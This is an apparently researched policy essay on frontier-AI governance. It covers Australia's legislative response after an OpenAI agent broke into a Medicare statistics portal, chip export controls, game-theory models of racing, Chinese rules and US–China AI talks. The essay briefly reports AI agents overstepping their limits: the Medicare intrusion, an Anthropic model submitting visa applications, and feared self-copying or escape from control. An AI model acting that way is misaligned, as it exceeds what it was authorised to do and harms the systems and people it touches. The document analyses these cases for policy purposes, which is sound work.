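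The government relied instead on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws. It promised A$30 million for an Australian AI Safety Institute, which would advise regulators but have no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. That is about a quarter of what AISI spends in a year. Some lawyers welcomed the decision to look for gaps in existing laws before writing new ones. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, objected that applying such laws to AI agents was like regulating drones with road rules.

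In April 2026 ministers still called established laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* pointed out, before the intrusion became public, that the national crisis plan also had no category for AI incidents.

In July, Albanese announced mandatory national AI standards and a new Office of AI to design them. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* describes this as a reversal and forecasts a bill early in 2027. The standards were to cover energy, water and safety, and the government promised to protect artists' copyright, according to the Australian Labor Party's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026). On 20 July the government outlined five further priorities, including privacy, safety at work and unfair pricing, according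 to MLex's *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026).

The intrusion cannot have caused the July decision, because not even OpenAI knew about it until August. But it made frontier models much more central to the plan. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had already argued in a speech that governments must respond to frontier risks "we cannot yet fully evidence", according to the text he published. After September, he could cite the intrusion as an example that voters could understand.

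The incident did not speed up the bill. In September Charlton said the government would introduce it by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. By November the government planned to publish more details by the end of 2026 and introduce the bill in 2027.

### What the review and the plan contain

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led what became known as the Rapid Review. The department's *Terms of Reference* gave the subject as "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident", so the review covered the government's own readiness as well as OpenAI's conduct. The government published the 18 recommendations but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

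Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations, but this does not commit them to mandatory reporting. The review recommended only that officials consider requiring time-bound reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by AI agents. It set no reporting rule or start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. Other recommendations concern sharing information between agencies and protecting companies that report incidents, near misses and security flaws.

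The review also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches of AI regulation and a new offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if it developed a model that caused harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, under which a company can be guilty if its agent pays a bribe abroad, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

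Such an offence would fill a gap. Australia's main computer crimes require a person who intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised, and there may have been no such person at OpenAI. Government sources thought the company was unlikely to have broken the law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police opened no investigation and said they had received no formal report of a crime. The government, which was the victim, had apparently not made a formal report.

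The plan of 10 November is more definite about what the law should contain. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
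- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish and maintain safety frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models and provide technical advice. All six duties reflect recommendations in the parliamentary committee's letter of 12 October.

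Most of the difficult questions remain open. The government has not set a date for the law to take effect or decided whether to define a frontier developer by computing power, capability or revenue. It has not said what counts as an incident, how many hours "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be or whether directors could face them. It also has not decided how much access to models evaluators will get.

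The definition of an incident matters most, as it does in California's law. A law that covered only serious harm would miss the Medicare intrusion, which killed nobody and whose direct implications Albanese called minor. The reference to misaligned behaviour is promising because it would let officials learn of a failure before it hurt anyone. On paper, the duty to maintain controls during development also goes further than the EU's AI Act, whose application to models still in testing is in dispute.

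The criminal offence could discourage the kind of internal check that uncovered the intrusion. The committee wanted to expand Australia's "limited use" protections, which restrict how officials can use information against the company that volunteered it. The November announcement did not mention these protections, although the government had accepted the review's recommendation to explore them.

The institute's capacity is another weakness. Prins Ralson, who runs the Australian Computer Society, asked about the people who would do the testing, "Where are those people in the plan?" Without them, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's account of what its model can do.

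### Why the government responded so quickly

The most obvious explanation for Australia's response is that the state was itself the victim. Being attacked seems to get a government to investigate, but something else has to make it legislate. Australian ministers did not need to be persuaded that the problem deserved their time, and they had a task force at work within a day. Other governments in a similar position did not promise a law. After the November attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, Andy Burnham ordered an urgent investigation and a rapid review of departments' defences, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). He did not propose a bill on frontier models. After an Anthropic model submitted visa applications, the American government told companies to report rogue behaviour but left reporting voluntary.

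The intrusion was also easy to describe. Nearly every Australian uses Medicare and would understand "An AI broke into Medicare." This sounded much worse than it was, because most people would think of their medical records, while the agent had reached statistics. That probably explains the public attention, but it explains less about the policy, because ministers had the facts and could have treated the intrusion as an embarrassing fault in an old website.

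OpenAI's delay made that harder. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in California in early September, before the company sent its email. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then. Charlton complained that the report was late, incomplete and sent to the wrong place, and rapid notification became one of the six duties. The government added to the delay by handling the email slowly, but the delay still explains much of what the plan contains.

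Finally, no large Australian developer stood to lose. In 2023 France and Germany fought the EU's rules for frontier models partly to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and Albanese faced no such pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic even told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The lack of a domestic developer made the plan politically easier but doesn't explain its timing, because Australia had no frontier developer in December 2025 either, when the government dropped its guardrails. The difference is that the guardrails would have applied to many Australian businesses that use AI, while the new duties fall on a few foreign companies.

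The timing owes more to the bill officials were already writing, because they could add rules for frontier models to it, as the EU had done after ChatGPT. Albanese also had a political reason to want strict rules. He hopes to attract data centres, which many Australians oppose, and he said the American midterm elections showed what happens to AI companies without a "social licence", meaning public acceptance. The government presented the six duties as a way to build trust and attract investment, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

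For people who want governments to act, this is moderately encouraging. An intrusion that did almost no harm changed what a government planned to put into law. But that government had decided two months earlier to legislate, and it had abandoned mandatory rules the previous December. Labor also lacks a majority in the Senate, so it will need votes from another party.

### What a country without frontier developers can demand

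Australia's main lever is access to its market. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and 2 per cent of it comes from Australia. Leaving would cost the company $1 billion a year. The company already writes safety frameworks and incident reports for the EU and Illinois, so if it could meet the Australian rules for $20 million, it would stay. But it would leave if Australia required it to delay every release worldwide and the delays cost it $3 billion. A country with a medium-sized market can therefore obtain information and some testing, but it cannot set the pace of development.

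Even a temporary ban can bring small changes. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and a check on users' ages. These changes were easy for OpenAI to make, and they did not affect how it tested its models for dangerous capabilities.

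Companies can threaten to withdraw too. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia over a bill that would have made it pay publishers. It restored the news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the bill. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine but signed deals with publishers instead. Australia is still willing to confront large foreign companies. It plans to sue Facebook and TikTok over its ban on social media accounts for under-16s, according to a headline in Hindustan Times' *Australia to create AI safety regulator, mandatory safety rules*. Having to sue also shows that a company can stay in the market without fully complying.

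When an AI company withdraws from a country to avoid regulation, the withdrawal protects people there from some harms but not others. Talkie, an AI companion service, now blocks Australian visitors while the country's online safety regulator investigates it. If the service was harming its users, Australians are safer without it. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal could have done so even if OpenAI had no Australian customers. A developer that left Australia could still lose control of an agent that attacked Australian computers, and the regulator would have lost its main leverage over the company.

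Australia would also lose tools for its own defence. Earlier in 2026 the Home Affairs Department told agencies that they did "not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. In October agencies had to take down and repair several websites after foreign researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. By November Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, wanted the government to use AI to find such flaws before others did. If the government needs a developer's best model for this work, it will hesitate to drive that developer away.

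A company that ignores the rules is easier to punish if it has property in the country. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, and ministers hope that developers will train models in Australia because this would give the authorities more "access and influence". A court could enforce a fine against such a company, and inspectors could visit its premises. But the investment would also give the developer influence over a government that wants the jobs. Neither fines nor restricting market access would do much against a foreign developer that has no Australian business and publishes its weights, because Australians could download the model.

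Independent evaluation may be the hardest duty to enforce. If the White House asked developers to keep new models from Australian testers, as it did with AISI, a statute would give them a legal reason to refuse the request. But a developer might instead delay releasing the model in Australia.

Countries in Australia's position could gain leverage over developers by setting the same requirements. On 21 September Australia joined more than 20 other countries in backing a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway for control of frontier models. If those countries adopted the same definitions and accepted the same incident report, a developer would spend little more to comply in all of them than in one, and it could lose access to all their markets if it refused. The call has not yet produced common rules, and Australia's choice of definitions in 2027 will show whether it intends to help write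 them.

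## The United States and China: rivalry and talks on safety

A country like Australia can set conditions for selling a model, but the United States and China have far more influence over how soon the most capable models are built. Each worries that the other will build them first. In a 2024 report, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). A government that followed this advice would take AI very seriously but could still make a catastrophe more likely.

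### When racing pays

Suppose two states each choose between developing AI cautiously and developing it fast. The illustrative numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to each state, with State A's payoff first.

| | State B is cautious | State B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| State A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| State A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by going fast and 3 by being cautious. If B is fast, A gets 1 by going fast and 0 by being cautious. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both go fast and get 1 each, although both would get 3 by being cautious.

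The payoff of 4 for racing alone is realistic only if the winner can enjoy its victory. If its rushed AI escaped control, the disaster would hurt the winner too, so suppose the payoff is only 2. A state that expects its rival to be cautious now does better by being cautious as well, getting 3 instead of 2. A state that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Mutual caution and mutual racing are therefore both stable.

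The choice between them depends on trust. If a state believes its rival will be cautious with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from caution and 1 + p from speed, so caution is the better choice when p is above one half. Verification gives the state a reason to raise its estimate of p. It can also reveal cheating early, so that the cautious state can speed up before it has lost much. If early warning raised the deceived state's payoff from 0 to 0.8, caution would be the better choice whenever p was above about 17 per cent.

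In the first game trust is useless, because a government gains most from racing when its rival is sure to be cautious. Talks can therefore do little good until governments believe that they would share in a disaster. Officials who hear only that AI is powerful (the attention hazard) will think they are in the first game.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

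If two teams know each other's skill and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its expected gain would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it stayed behind, where e is the enmity between the teams. It stays behind as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

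The paper also found, surprisingly, that the danger rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. In its model, two teams that discover they are equally capable (Δ = 0) abandon safety altogether. This complicates Karnofsky's advice to gather intelligence on foreign AI. Such intelligence is reassuring only if it shows that the rival is far behind. However, the finding concerns only knowledge of capabilities. The model gives teams no way to prove they are keeping a promise to be careful, which verification would allow.

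### Chip controls since 2022

In late August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China its A100 and H100, the chips that most developers wanted for large training runs. In October the department made this a general rule, said it would normally refuse licences, and added controls on machines for making advanced chips. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The department justified the rules by citing China's weapons programmes and surveillance, not a need for more time for safety research.

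The first rules required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but had slower links. The department closed this gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's calculating power and more memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them.

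In April 2025 President Trump's administration began requiring licences to export the H20 chip to China. In July it promised to grant them, and in August it agreed to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. That December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power, for a 25 per cent share. A regulation in January 2026 let officials approve H200 sales case by case.

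By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, but that few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

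### Whether the controls bought time

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. This is the best evidence that the American export controls worked, because DeepSeek is one of the companies they were meant to restrain. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 of them that year. Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, though nobody knows how much of that lag the controls caused.

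People who argue that the export controls failed usually cite DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800 chips and came close to the best American models of the time. But Nvidia had sold H800s to China legally until October 2023, so V3 shows the effect of the gap in the first rules and is little evidence about the later ones. Smuggling is a better objection. CNAS estimated that smugglers took somewhere between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips to China in 2024.

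If the controls did gain time, the United States has used little of it for safety. A seven-month lead would be more than twice as long as a 90-day government review of a new model. Yet Trump delayed his June 2026 order partly because he feared it would weaken the lead over China, and then signed a version with a 30-day review. Bessent still describes the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

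The controls have also made relations worse. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and other materials used in chips and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for tighter chip rules, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) from VOA, the American state broadcaster. China has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027. On 1 December 2026 its commerce ministry called the American limits on chips and rented computing power an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to HK01's *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白*.

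The race began before the controls, though. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and in 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The controls made self-sufficiency more urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic chip makers whose products they might otherwise have avoided.

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formula, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a 50 per cent chance of disaster. If chip controls widen the lead to 0.3 without changing the enmity, the chance falls to 25 per cent. If they also double the enmity to 0.8, it rises to about 63 per cent. In this model, a policy that widens the lead makes people safer only if it raises enmity by a smaller proportion. The real quantities are unknown, but people who argue about chip controls usually discuss only the lead or only the enmity.

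Export controls may also affect whether anyone can limit AI later, because Peter Barnett's plan for doing so depends on chip production staying in few places. The case for controlling chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for controlling chips, since refusing to sell China chips gives it a reason to build its own factories, which is difficult without the machines. Scarce chips also push Chinese developers to find methods that need less computing power, which they often publish. Such methods would make Barnett's limit on training harder to enforce.

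US chip export controls probably slowed China down and made the rivalry more entrenched. The reversals of 2025 wasted some of the benefit, because Beijing had already faced the political consequences of retaliating before Washington offered to sell it better chips.

### What Beijing requires of its own developers

China regulated chatbots before the United States or the EU did. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and registration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most public chatbots. Baidu, for example, needed official approval before it could open Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, had registered 302 services.

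China was thus willing to delay its own companies' products while they were behind, but mainly to control speech. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids incitement to overthrow the state. A technical document from 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, sets out how companies should test for this. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The document lists 31 risks to test for, including subversion, discrimination and breach of copyright. It also says developers should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but it sets no test for these.

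The law also has the same kind of gap as the EU's, because Article 2 exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

Chinese bodies have addressed severe risks mostly in voluntary documents. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which listed the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. That December, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and research frontier risks.

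In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the most specific document, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It sets "yellow lines", beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and "red lines", which a developer should not cross. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

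These documents may not change much. The industry alliance cannot punish a company that breaks its promise, and Chinese developers have published much less about their safety tests than the leading American ones. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI had orders to look for faults in foreign models, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason. A company can evidently pass China's registration with weak protection against the misuse that worries AI safety researchers.

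Beijing can enforce stricter rules whenever it wants, since it can take a service offline without going to court. It is probably cautious about doing so for the same reason Washington is.

China has also tried to shape international rules. Xi Jinping's *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and attempts to cut countries off from the supply chain, a clear reference to American chip controls. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. China's proposals mix safety with its commercial interests, as American proposals do with American interests. Neither Chinese proposal provides for inspections.

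### Talks from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration at Britain's summit in November 2023. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not commit its signatories to specific action. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but published no results.

The two governments were more specific about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise required little of either leader, because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It had no means of verification, but officials on each side could quote it to their own generals.

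Talks resumed under Trump as part of trade negotiations. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two sides had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier, so this was the first dialogue only within the trade talks. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, according to the Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The next day, as Xi visited Washington, the White House announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

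The governments described the deal differently. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Chinese accounts kept the term "AI". Gilad Abiri calls the talks the China-US AI dialogue in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), as does Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The difference in names matters only if the two sides come to disagree about which systems the deal covers.

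A larger difficulty is that the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, as the Greek InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* notes. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports two very different views of which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down. The attack on Hugging Face would qualify under Triolo's view but might well not under Chan's.

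Triolo also points out that each government must first hear about incidents from its own companies. Since November 2025, China has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, although the rule was not written for AI agents. No federal law in the United States requires developers to report such incidents. OpenAI took up to 40 days to tell Australia about an intrusion it had already discovered, and a hotline between presidents would not have sped up that disclosure.

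Prompt reporting inside a government is easier to arrange. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An AI channel would need a similar system at both ends, with staff who could tell an accident from an attack.

The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would take the talks beyond past incidents, which Abiri also wants. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of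 the meeting. By early December neither government had confirmed that the meeting took place or published any result.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he said no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a drone choose and kill a target by itself once a person had approved the operation. Eight months earlier, Trump's defence secretary had punished Anthropic for refusing to allow such weapons.

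China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The agreement covers more decisions than the 2024 Lima statement but has less standing, because both governments put the Lima promise in writing.

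### Whether rivals can slow down together

The claim that no state will slow down alone is only partly right. China delayed its own chatbots, and the EU put duties on frontier developers without waiting for other governments. States accept some disadvantage when it is small or serves another purpose. But the claim has held so far for deliberate slowdowns at the frontier. Neither the United States nor China has knowingly given up a position in the race for the sake of safety, and Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed any global rules that would stifle the technology.

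Bitter rivals have sometimes agreed to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Each could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance, but they left underground tests out of the ban because they could not agree on inspections. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a treaty in 1987. Their ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

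Talks also tend to fail when relations are at their worst. A 1998 agreement between the American and Chinese armed forces provides for regular meetings to prevent accidents at sea and in the air. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. During the suspension, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Officers held another round of meetings in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

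The AI dialogue looks at least as fragile, because it is tied to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. In late November the United States announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China. If the truce collapses, the officials who run the dialogue will also be running the trade war. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September deal might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, because China is close enough to the lead to think it can catch up.

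An incident channel can work despite some mistrust, since a warning is useful even from an enemy, but a slowdown requires much better evidence of what the other side is doing. Barnett argues that almost any lasting restraint requires states to verify each other's conduct. States that did not trust chip-monitoring devices could switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose whatever useful work the chips were doing. They would also have to check for secret research, perhaps by interviewing scientists regularly. A secret programme would be harder to hide because few people can advance frontier AI, but a state might still refuse to open its military laboratories.

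No government is known to have tried these methods on a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that an American AGI project should include a team to develop them and work with other countries on common standards. This work takes years, and a state can begin it alone without giving up any of its lead.
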